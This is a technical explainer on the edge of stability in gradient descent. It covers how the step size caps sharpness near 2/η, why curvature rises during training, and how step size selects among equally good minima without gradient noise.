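# The edge of stability: how step size selects among solutions without gradient noise

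## Gradient descent, sharpness and the sources of randomness in training

The edge of stability is a regime of neural network training in which the largest curvature of the training loss settles near 2/η, where η is the optimizer's step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) named the regime in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, having found it in networks trained without random sampling of data. A modern network usually has a vast number of weight settings that fit its training data equally well. Researchers have mostly attributed the choice among them to the randomness of ordinary training, but the step size's limit on curvature could explain part of that choice without any randomness.

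### Loss, gradient and step size

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The training loss L measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples at a given setting of the weights. Common choices are the squared error and, for classification, the cross-entropy, which is high when the network puts a low probability on the right class. The gradient ∇L collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way, over and over:

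θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and η is the step size, or learning rate.

In full-batch gradient descent (GD), every update uses the exact gradient over the whole training set. Practitioners rarely train this way because each small update requires a pass through all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient on a random subset of the examples, called a mini-batch. The estimate equals the full-batch gradient on average but usually differs from it at any one step, and this difference is the gradient noise. Full-batch GD has no gradient noise, so the starting weights and the update rule determine all later weights.

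Gradient descent (GD) takes steps of finite length, so it can overshoot and depart from gradient flow, the smooth downhill path it would follow in the limit of ever smaller steps. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) studies GD as the repeated application of a map and concludes that the learning rate is a structural parameter of training that affects which solution a run reaches.

### Where 2/η comes from

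Take a loss with one weight and constant curvature, f(x) = ½ax² + bx + c, with a > 0. Its minimum lies at x* = −b/a, and its gradient is ax + b, which equals a(x − x*). One step of gradient descent therefore gives

xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − x*)

Every step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηa. If ηa is below 1, the factor is between 0 and 1, and x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the factor is between −1 and 0, so x jumps across the minimum at each step and lands closer to it. If ηa exceeds 2, the factor is below −1 and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary, a = 2/η, is the stability threshold.

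With many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, replaces a. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. On a quadratic, the error along each direction evolves independently, following the one-dimensional rule, so stability depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which is called the sharpness, S.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the point with a quadratic bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is about 22.2, above both. Each step multiplies the error along the steep direction by −0.8 and the error along the shallow one by 0.91, and after ten steps about 11% and 39% of them remain. At η = 0.11 the threshold falls to about 18.2. The shallow direction now does slightly better, with a factor of 0.89, but the steep factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the error there has grown sixfold. One direction with too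 much curvature is enough to ruin the run. (Momentum, a common addition that carries over part of the previous step, changes the number but not the argument: with momentum parameter β, the standard version diverges above (2 + 2β)/η.)

The Hessian of a neural network's loss changes from point to point, so the loss is not quadratic. Near any one minimum, though, a quadratic approximates it well, and the threshold determines whether GD can settle there. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (Nar and Sastry, 2018) gives a small example, f(x) = (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)², which is zero at x = 1 and at x = 2. The curvature is 4 at the first minimum and 10 at the second, so GD can settle at x = 1 only if η is below 0.5, and at x = 2 only if η is below 0.2. If GD starts at a random point with η = 0.3 and converges to a minimum, that minimum is almost surely x = 1.

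Nar and Sastry point out that stability is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, since a run may bounce forever around a minimum that is too sharp for the step size, even though a flatter one exists elsewhere.

A selector, as used here, is any feature of training that makes some minima more likely outcomes than others with the same training loss. In this example the step size is a selector, and gradient noise plays no part.

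### Minima with the same loss and different sharpness

The minima of a neural network's loss are usually not isolated, because most networks are overparametrized, meaning that they have more weights than the training set has values to fit. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers a smooth network with n weights, one output and d training examples. A perfect fit must satisfy d equations in n unknowns, and each equation typically removes one dimension, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, there would be 950,000 independent directions in which to move without spoiling the fit. For the squared error, the Hessian at a typical point of the surface has n − d zero eigenvalues, which correspond to directions along the surface, and d positive ones, which measure how steeply the loss rises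 away from it. The theorem does not require this steepness to be the same everywhere on the surface.

It also does not make the surface a single connected piece. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that when a network is wider than the task requires, global minima that were separate points in the smaller network belong to one connected set. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) cites supporting empirical work from 2018, which found curved paths of low loss between the end points of separate training runs.

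The smallest network with a connected family of minima has two weights. Pass an input of 1 through a weight u and then a weight v, and ask for the output y. The loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − y)²

and every pair with uv = y is a minimum. For y = 1 these include (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), and together they trace a hyperbola. The Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − y off it. On the hyperbola the off-diagonal entry becomes uv, so the determinant, u²v² − (uv)², is zero. One eigenvalue is then zero (the direction along the hyperbola), and the other equals the sum of the diagonal:

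S = u² + v²

The flattest minima are the balanced ones, where u and v have the same size and S = 2|y|. Out along the arms of the hyperbola S grows without bound. A given step size leaves stable only the minima with u² + v² < 2/η. For y = 1 and positive u, that comes to:

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Stable minima |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | u between 0.22 and 4.47 |
| 0.4 | 5 | u between 0.46 and 2.19 |
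| 0.9 | 2.22 | u between 0.79 and 1.26 |
| above 1 | below 2 | none |

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove the result in the last row, that all the minima are unstable once η|y| exceeds 1. Their proof holds for any target, and also when u and v are vectors.

In larger networks, too, the sharpness can change while the function stays the same. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) shows that any loss that depends on two weights only through their product has minima of arbitrarily large sharpness. Gan also notes that Dinh and colleagues had made a similar observation about networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the sharpness but leaves the function exactly the same.

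So every minimum on the hyperbola computes the same function, and the choice among them makes no difference to a user of the network. But minima of equal loss can also compute different functions, which agree on the training examples and differ on other inputs. Both cases are ties, meaning that two or more different solutions fit the training data equally well. A selector that breaks ties between solutions computing the same function may have little effect on ties between solutions computing different functions.

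The threshold also leaves open which of the stable minima a run will reach. Under gradient flow the starting point settles that, because the imbalance u² − v² stays constant along the whole path. Finite steps break this rule in a definite way. Write r = uv − y for the current error. A step of GD replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru, and on squaring and subtracting, the cross terms cancel:

new imbalance = (1 − η²r²) × old imbalance

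With η = 0.1 and an error of 1, one step removes 1% of the imbalance. As long as η|r| stays below √2, every step with a nonzero error shrinks the imbalance, and since the flattest minima are the balanced ones, the run moves towards flatter regions. Hofmann derives this identity exactly, without any noise. The starting point still matters, because the initial weights determine the imbalance that the steps shrink. Two runs with different starts will generally converge to different minima, each flatter than the one gradient flow would have reached from the same start.

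### What a seed controls

A pseudo-random number generator supplies the many random draws in a training run. The same seed, the number that starts the generator, produces the same draws. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what depends on these draws: the initial weights, the order in which SGD visits the examples (which determines the mini-batches), data augmentation (randomly cropping or flipping images to artificially enlarge a training set), and dropout (switching off random units during training). Some losses require further draws. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, studied image generators whose loss adds fresh Gaussian noise at every update.

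Training runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding in the hardware. Computers hold numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. As *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, graphics processors split large sums into parts that they compute in parallel, and the total depends on the order in which they combine the parts. That order can change from one run to the next. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms, and some standard operations vary between runs unless the user switches to deterministic versions, which are often slower.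 Summers and Dinneen report a slowdown of about 15% in the low-level library they tested. The rounding differences are tiny, about 0.003% for a single operation in one of their tests, but training can magnify even a change in the last bit of one weight into a visibly different network.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, use an established division between algorithmic sources of randomness, such as initial weights, batch order, augmentation and dropout, and implementation sources, such as parallel computation and rounding. Removing gradient noise by using full-batch GD eliminates only one of these sources, batch order. Full-batch GD sums the gradients of all the examples at every step, so the order of the data affects only the rounding. The initial weights are still random, and augmentation and dropout, if used, still make the gradient vary from step to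 step. Without augmentation and dropout, and with the rounding order held constant, the run is deterministic given its initial weights, which still change with the seed.

### The credit usually given to noise

The standard explanation for why training finds flat minima is gradient noise. According to *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Keskar and colleagues argued in 2017 that the noise of small batches keeps SGD out of sharp minima, and a year later both Jastrzębski and colleagues and Smith and Le likened that noise to a temperature that lets the weights escape from narrow valleys. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend a current version of this explanation in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their SGD runs from a single starting point reached several distinct solutions, all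 with zero training error and separated by barriers of higher loss. When they switched a run to full-batch GD partway through, it descended within the valley it was in. Later switches led to flatter valleys, until the choice of valley became fixed.

Yang and colleagues measure the strength of the noise by η/B, where B is the number of examples in a mini-batch. A larger η both strengthens the noise and lowers the threshold 2/η, so an experiment that varies only the step size cannot separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues also varied the batch size. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) separates the effects theoretically by taking η towards zero, where the threshold is so high that it excludes no minima. In that limit, SGD is biased towards the minima at which mini-batch gradients fluctuate least, which need not be the flattest, and full-batch GD has no such bias. Conversely,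 full-batch GD with a large η keeps the threshold and removes the noise.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained networks without gradient noise, using full batches and explicit regularization (deliberate penalties on the solution), and matched the performance of SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Two methods with equal accuracy can still reach different solutions, so this result leaves open how much of the choice among equally good minima remains without gradient noise, and whether that choice is the same for every seed. A deterministic rule does not guarantee the same choice when its starting point is random. Liang and Montúfar found that near the largest step size that still converges, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead to minima of very different sharpness.

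The answer matters because networks with equal training loss can rely on different features of the data and so behave differently on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but some classified strings by the number of opening and closing parentheses and others by whether the parentheses were properly nested. The random seed was among the factors that determined which method a model used.

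## Progressive sharpening: why curvature rises during training

The threshold 2/η constrains a run only if the sharpness rises enough to reach it, as it does in many networks. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch GD overwhelmingly tends to keep raising the sharpness while it is below 2/η. They named this progressive sharpening but did not know why it happens. Later work has produced several partial explanations, mostly for models much simpler than the networks people use.

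### The coefficient α

Sharpness is a function of the weights, so it has a gradient of its own, ∇S, which points in the direction in which the largest curvature grows fastest. (This gradient exists wherever the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is distinct from the second largest.) To a first approximation, a step of GD changes the sharpness by −η∇L·∇S. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a symbol to the part that does not depend on the step size:

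α = −∇L · ∇S

If α is positive, moving down the loss gradient increases the sharpness S by about ηα per step. The definition doesn't require α to be positive, but experiments show that it usually is in neural networks.

The two-weight network with loss ½(uv − y)² shows what the sign depends on. Take y = 1 and start with equal weights, u = v = w. Once w² exceeds ½, the sharpness is 3w² − 1 and

α = 6w²(1 − w²)

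At w = 0.9 the sharpness is 1.43 and α is 0.92, so one step with η = 0.1 raises the sharpness by about 0.09. In a run that starts near zero, the sharpness begins just under 1, falls to ½ while a different direction has the largest curvature, and then rises to 2 at the minimum. In a run that starts at w = 2, where the output is too large, α is negative and the sharpness falls from 11 to the same 2, so sharpening in this example depends on approaching the target from below.

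*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* also makes the general point that rising sharpness alone is not evidence that training prefers sharp solutions. If all runs end at the same sharpness, it must rise in runs that start below that level and fall in runs that start above it.

### How far the sharpness rises

In their basic measurement, Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and tanh activations on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used the squared error and a step size of η = 2/600, which was small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the beginning, the sharpness rose until training ended at 99% accuracy.

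Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard deep convolutional architecture for images, on the whole of CIFAR-10. They followed gradient flow with an accurate numerical method instead of taking ordinary GD steps, so that they could see how sharpness changes without instability. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6, a factor of about 350. To stay below its threshold throughout such a run, GD would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, GD finished training in 329 steps.

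The upward pressure also persists after the sharpness has stopped rising. Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, where feedback from the oscillating weights holds it, and then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

### Where the rise is weak, or reverses

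With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw output shrinks. For two classes, this derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The Hessian is approximately an average, over the training examples, of this derivative times a matrix built from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, GD can lower the loss further just by scaling up the last layer, which pushes p towards 1 and the derivative towards 0.

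Cohen and colleagues tracked the two parts separately in a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. The matrix part kept growing until the end of training, even as the sharpness fell, so the fall came from the factor. With squared error the factor is constant, and the sharpness does not fall in this way.

The same factor can also drive the sharpness up. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves this for a very small network trained with two-class cross-entropy. The network's margins, signed scores for how confidently right or wrong its predictions are, start far from zero, where the factor is tiny. As they move towards zero, the factor grows, and for step sizes of at least 0.9 and suitable starting weights, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. The set of active ReLU units stays fixed during this time, so the rise comes entirely from the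 loss function. The sharpness rises for a different reason in the tanh network, where the squared error rules out this mechanism.

Progressive sharpening also depends on the network's width and depth and on the data. Cohen and colleagues used gradient flow with cross-entropy to train networks with two hidden layers, varying the width from 32 to 1,024 units with five random starts for each width. Peak sharpness was lower on average in the wider networks. This is consistent with theory for infinitely wide networks, whose Hessian stays constant during training under a particular scaling of the weights. Such a network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights and learns no new features. The trend may depend on the loss, since Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, did not see it clearly with squared error.

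In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that shallow networks sharpened less than deep ones, and that small or easy datasets produced less sharpening than large ones. With one combination, batch normalization (which rescales a layer's signals during training) and squared error, the sharpness sometimes started high, dropped steeply and never recovered.

### Growth of the output layer

*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022) traces the rise in sharpness to the last layer's weights. The gradient of the output with respect to any earlier weight has the last layer's weights as a factor, so doubling them doubles those gradients and quadruples their contribution to the curvature. If that contribution dominates, as it did in the paper's experiments, the sharpness should follow the squared norm of the last layer.

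That norm obeys a simple equation. Let A be the last layer's weights, F the outputs on the n training examples, Y the labels, and D = F − Y the errors. For the squared error, under gradient flow,

d‖A‖²/dt = −(4/n) D·F

If the outputs start at zero and the principal directions of the curvature stay fixed, each component of F grows towards its label without passing it. The error then has the opposite sign to the output in every component, so D·F is negative and the norm grows until the fit is perfect. As in the two-weight example, the norm grows while the outputs are still too small.

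Li and colleagues proved much of this argument for two-layer linear networks. If the network is wide enough and the data's eigenvalues are suitably spaced, the sharpness rises at every step until either the errors are small or a matrix closely related to the curvature has an eigenvalue above 1/η. Because 1/η is half the stability threshold, the theorem covers only part of the rise.

For deeper networks, Li and colleagues assume the link between norm and sharpness. It held at most steps in their experiments, but over longer stretches the sharpness sometimes oscillated around 2/η while the norm kept growing. They concede that a full explanation has to include the other layers.

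### Growth that compounds

Progressive sharpening may not require layers. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) studies models whose outputs are quadratic functions of the weights, with no network structure. A model that is linear in its weights has constant curvature under the squared error, so quadratic models are the next simplest case.

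Take a single output with error z, and let J be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Near a good fit, the sharpness is the squared length of J. The second derivatives of the output form a constant matrix with eigenvalues ωᵢ, and the component of J along each of its eigenvectors follows

dJᵢ²/dt = −2zωᵢJᵢ²

under gradient flow. Components with ωᵢ opposite in sign to the error grow, and the rest shrink. The error never changes sign under gradient flow, so the same components go on growing for the whole run.

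Suppose two components start equal, with eigenvalues ω and −ω. After some training, one has been multiplied by eˣ and the other by e⁻ˣ. Their sum has risen by only 0.5% at x = 0.1, but by 54% at x = 1. The shrinking component can lose at most its starting value, while the growing one has no such limit. In the two-weight network, (u + v)² grows and (u − v)² shrinks in this way while the output is too small.

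Agarwala and colleagues prove a version of progressive sharpening for large models with many outputs and random coefficients. At the start of training, the expected rate of change of the largest eigenvalue is zero, but its expected acceleration is positive. This acceleration is proportional to the variance of the initial errors, so larger errors give more sharpening.

The theorem describes only initialization, and its random coefficients do not resemble those of a trained network. Agarwala and colleagues also tested the idea on a small real network by replacing it with its quadratic approximation around the starting weights. The approximation followed the network's curvature early in training but did not reproduce the sharpening. Compounding growth can produce sharpening in generic nonlinear models, but in that network the second derivatives at initialization were not enough to produce it.

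### Depth and the difficulty of the data

Neither account predicts how sharp a given network will become on a given dataset. Yoo and colleagues do so for a linear network with a single neuron in each layer, whose output is the product of one weight vector u, applied to the input, and D − 1 single weights, where D is now the depth. Their central quantity is the difficulty of the dataset:

Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

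σᵢ measures how strongly the training inputs vary along their i-th principal direction, and dᵢ is the part of the labels that the model must produce from that direction. If the inputs barely vary along a direction but the labels depend on it, the model needs a large weight along that direction. Q is the squared length of the smallest weight vector that lets a plain linear model fit the data.

The predicted sharpness follows in two steps. A perfect fit requires the layers to multiply to a vector of length √Q. If they are balanced, meaning equal in size, each has a squared size of Q^(1/D), and the D − 1 layers after the first multiply to a squared size of Q^((D−1)/D). The curvature along the first layer is this product times the largest variation in the inputs, averaged over N examples:

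predicted sharpness = (σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

The exact sharpness at a balanced minimum includes a further term, which was tiny on the image data that Yoo and colleagues used. Averages for cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Training images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, depth 2 | Predicted sharpness, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
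| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

More data makes the task harder and the solution sharper. Depth amplifies the effect when Q is above 1 and reverses it when Q is below 1, which the earlier experiments had not suggested. Yoo and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on random two-class subsets. The prediction correlated at 0.99 with the final sharpness of five-layer linear networks 2,048 units wide, and at 0.81 with that of four-layer tanh networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The absolute values did not match, unsurprisingly, since the real networks had many neurons per layer and unbalanced starting weights.

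This is the most useful of the three accounts for judging in advance whether a run will reach its threshold, but it covers only the sharpness at the end of the path. How much the sharpness rises also depends on its initial value, which in the two-layer model grows with the variance of the initial weights. The theory also assumes squared error and a run that reaches a perfect fit. It does not identify which examples cause the rise; Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), cited by Yoo and colleagues, attribute it to outlying examples with opposing signals.

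For deep linear networks more generally, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* derives a minimum curvature, measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, that every perfect fit must have. Any training algorithm that starts below this minimum must therefore increase the curvature to fit the data perfectly.

### Whether the rise happens at all

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, studied when sharpening appears. They trained a small tanh network on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps per run, always from the same initialization, using ten optimizers and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They then repeated the sweep on a convolutional network and a small transformer. To compare optimizers, they multiplied the step size by each optimizer's total gain, which is 1 for plain SGD and 10 for standard momentum with β = 0.9.

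With the smallest effective step sizes, the sharpness ended below its starting value and the loss hardly changed. In a middle range, the sharpness ended above its starting value, and the curves for all ten optimizers nearly coincided. With larger steps, the sharpness settled at a level inversely proportional to the effective step size. Lee and Lee conclude that progressive sharpening appears only if the sharpness settles above its starting value. It did not appear when the step size was large enough to keep the final sharpness below the initial value.

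The behavior in the lowest range probably reflects the length of the runs more than the small steps. At a step size of 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps cover a training time (step size times number of steps) of 0.02, whereas the VGG network of Cohen and colleagues needed about 15. Lee and Lee's curves overlap when plotted against training time, so the runs with tiny steps had apparently covered only the start of a shared path, where the initial dip occurs. Their batches of 4,096 images introduced some gradient noise, but the agreement between optimizers below the threshold suggests that the rise in curvature comes from the network and its data.

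Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, aims at a stronger result, that GD is forced towards 2/η from any starting point. The argument begins with an exact formula for one step. If the step has length ℓₖ and the curvature along it averages rₖ (with more weight on the early part of the step), then

change in loss = −½ ℓₖ² (2/η − rₖ)

The loss falls when rₖ is below 2/η and rises when it is above. Adding up all the steps gives

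Σ ℓₖ² (2/η − rₖ) = 2 × (initial loss − final loss)

The right-hand side is at most twice the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. If E is the sum of the squared step lengths, the curvature must exceed the threshold or come within 2 × (that gap)/E of it somewhere along the run. Litman shows that the bound applies to the true sharpness at some point along a step. The only assumption about the network is that its loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU units unless they are smoothed.

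The strength of the bound depends on E. If a run keeps taking sizeable steps, E grows without bound and the curvature has to approach 2/η. If the steps shrink quickly as the run converges, E stays finite and the bound can be vacuous. For example, suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1 on the loss ½x² with η = 0.5, so that the threshold 2/η is 4. Each step halves x, the squared step lengths add up to E = ⅓, and the initial loss is ½. The theorem then guarantees a curvature of at least 4 − 3 = 1, which is the curvature the loss has everywhere.

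The theorem shows that a run which never settles must have steps whose curvature comes arbitrarily close to the threshold or passes it. It does not show that sharpness must rise, so the cause of any rise still has to come from the network and the data.

### What this means for selection

Let S₀ be the initial sharpness and S_max the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path from a given start. Cohen and colleagues found that many networks, though not all, follow this path closely at any step size η until the sharpness reaches 2/η. For those networks, if η is below 2/S_max, the sharpness never reaches 2/η. The step size then changes how many steps the run takes but has almost no influence on which minimum it reaches, because the starting weights and the data determine that. If η is between 2/S_max and 2/S₀, the run has to leave the path partway, at a point that depends on η.

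For the VGG network, this range runs from about 0.0009 to 0.32, which includes any practical step size. In a wide or shallow network on an easy task, S_max may be only slightly above S₀, which makes the range very narrow. The two-weight network is like this. Under gradient flow, it ends at a sharpness of √(C² + 4y²), where C is the initial imbalance u² − v². With y = 1 and small initial weights, this sharpness is nearly 2, so the whole path stays below the threshold for any step size up to about 1, even though infinitely many sharper minima exist. How much the step size can affect which solution training reaches therefore depends on the task and, through S_max, on the initial weights.

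Developers of language models usually lower the step size during pretraining, which raises the threshold. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that sharpness rose across the pretraining checkpoints of five language models, and attributes the rise to the falling step size. The evidence is indirect, because measuring the true sharpness of a large model requires too much computation. The paper instead measured how much a model's predictions changed when random noise was added to its weights, and checked this measure against true sharpness only in a model with 14 million parameters.

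*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) tracked batch sharpness, the expected curvature of a mini-batch loss along that mini-batch's own gradient. Raising the stability threshold partway through small-batch runs made batch sharpness climb again, and the runs gradually approached those that had used the new settings from the start. At intermediate batch sizes, the network had already effectively converged, and batch sharpness stayed the same. A large initial step size can therefore still affect the final solution after the step size is reduced, provided the network has already fit the data by then.

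## The edge of stability and the mechanism that holds it

On a quadratic loss, GD diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and for a while a neural network does the same. Cohen and colleagues trained their small tanh network with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. When the sharpness reached 200, they computed the top eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curved most, and tracked the weights along it as training continued. The weights jumped from one side to the other at every step, a little further each time. At first the jumps were too small to keep the loss from falling smoothly, but about 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked.

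Then, unlike on a quadratic, the jumps stopped growing, and the loss began falling again, unevenly from step to step but reliably over hundreds of steps. The sharpness stayed close to 2/η from then on. With squared error it was barely above this value, and with cross-entropy the gap was small but visible.

The sharpness started rising again after the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, and Cohen and colleagues saw the same thing on other architectures. So before the cut, training was still pushing the sharpness up, and the instability at 2/η was holding it down.

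Momentum provides another check because it changes the threshold without changing η. With η = 0.01 and a momentum parameter of 0.9, the threshold is 380 for standard momentum and about 136 for Nesterov's variant. At each setting that Cohen and colleagues tried, the sharpness rose to the predicted threshold and leveled off there. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the finding to methods that measure the length of a step differently, such as those that update one block of weights at a time, with sharpness redefined to match.

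### Earlier observations

Parts of this picture were already in print. In 2018, Wu, Ma and E, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, trained networks by full-batch GD on 1,000 images, from five random initializations per step size, and measured the sharpness of the solutions:

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Mean sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Mean sharpness, FashionMNIST |
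|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 198.9 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Their theory required only that the sharpness not exceed 2/η, and they were surprised that nearly every value was right at the limit when flatter minima were available. They suggested that sharp minima might be much more numerous than flat ones. Progressive sharpening offers a simpler explanation, that the sharpness started low and rose until something stopped it. It would also explain the value of 53.5, if the sharpness in those runs stopped growing before it reached 200.

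Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, found a similar pattern in SGD. The largest eigenvalues rose to a peak and then leveled off or declined, and the peak was lower for larger step sizes and smaller batches. In a small convolutional network, moving twice the usual distance along only the sharpest direction raised the loss by 2.1% on average, while moving half the usual distance lowered it by about 2%, so an ordinary step was already long enough to carry the weights across the valley in that direction.

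*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of early training. It assumes that sharpness grows unless further growth would make training unstable, and that if training does become unstable, sharpness falls at the next step. The model's stability condition for SGD reduces to 2/η when the batch is the whole training set. This is close to a prediction of the edge of stability, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, but the model assumes the fall in sharpness without deriving it, and the 2020 experiments all used SGD, in which sharpness does not settle at one value.

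### Starting above the threshold

A run can also begin with more curvature than its step size allows. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved a case of this exactly. Their simplest model is a wide version of the two-weight network. The weights u and v become lists of n numbers each, the input is 1, the target is 0, and the output is f = u·v/√n. The curvature is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness at a minimum. One step of GD with the loss ½f² gives

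f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ′ = λ − (ηf²/n)(4 − ηλ)

where primes mark values at the next step. While f is small compared with √n, λ hardly changes and f follows the quadratic rule, growing if ηλ is above 2. But the change in λ is proportional to f², and it is negative as long as ηλ is below 4. A large enough output therefore lowers the curvature, and once λ is safely below 2/η, f shrinks to zero.

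With η = 1, n = 1,000 and a start at λ = 3 and f = 1, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 336 in six steps, while λ falls to 1.8. One step later λ is 0.32, and the run converges with λ near 0.24. Lewkowycz and colleagues named this the catapult effect because it throws the weights from a sharp region into a flat one. If ηλ starts above 4, both the loss and λ grow, and the run diverges. They found that real networks with ReLU units could still train up to about ηλ = 12.

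The effect needs no gradient noise. In the model, the number of steps it takes grows only with the logarithm of the width, so in practical networks it happens within the first hundred steps or so. In the example, the curvature ends at about an eighth of the threshold, whereas at the edge of stability it stays near the threshold. It doesn't rise again because the two-weight network sharpens only when its output is too small, and with a target of 0 the output is always too large. To hold the sharpness near 2/η, a network needs something that raises it as well as something that lowers it.

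### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The downward push does not depend on the catapult model. A loss with two weights x and c shows where it comes from:

L = ½cx²

For positive c this is a valley whose floor runs along x = 0, and c is the curvature across it. The derivative with respect to c is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the floor, so a GD step from either side lowers c and moves the weights towards a wider part of the valley. The oscillation changes the sign of x at every step, but this doesn't affect the push on c, which depends on x².

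Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this happens in general. Let u now be the top eigenvector of the Hessian H, with length 1, so that S = uᵀHu. Suppose the weights move slightly and H changes by dH and u by du. Then

dS = uᵀ(dH)u + 2(du)ᵀHu

Since Hu = Su, the last term equals 2S(du·u). A vector whose length stays at 1 can only turn, so du is perpendicular to u and this term vanishes. What remains is the change in the Hessian measured along u, and the third derivatives of the loss determine that change. Hence

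∇S = ∇³L(u, u)

where the right-hand side is the array of third derivatives with u inserted in two of its three places, which leaves a vector. The identity holds if the largest eigenvalue is distinct from the next one.

The same vector appears in the gradient of the loss. Let θ* be a point where the sharpness is 2/η, and let x be the displacement of the weights from θ* along u. A quadratic approximation of the loss gives the gradient to first order in x. The next term is ½x²∇³L(u, u), which equals ½x²∇S. Since GD subtracts the gradient and x² is positive for a displacement in either direction, this term moves the weights against ∇S, towards lower sharpness. Damian and colleagues named this self-stabilization.

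Two numbers are then enough to follow the process. One is x. The other is y = ∇S·(θ − θ*), the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, to a first approximation. Along u, the loss behaves like a quadratic with curvature 2/η + y, and the rule for quadratics gives x′ = x − η(2/η + y)x, or

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

The sharpness changes for two reasons. The ordinary downhill movement raises it by ηα per step, with α = −∇L·∇S as before, and the extra term in the gradient lowers it by η times ½x²‖∇S‖². Writing β for the squared norm of ∇S (it has nothing to do with momentum here),

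y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

This derivation assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that ∇L and ∇S at θ* point along directions with no curvature. Damian and colleagues prove their main theorem without these simplifications and keep track of the errors.

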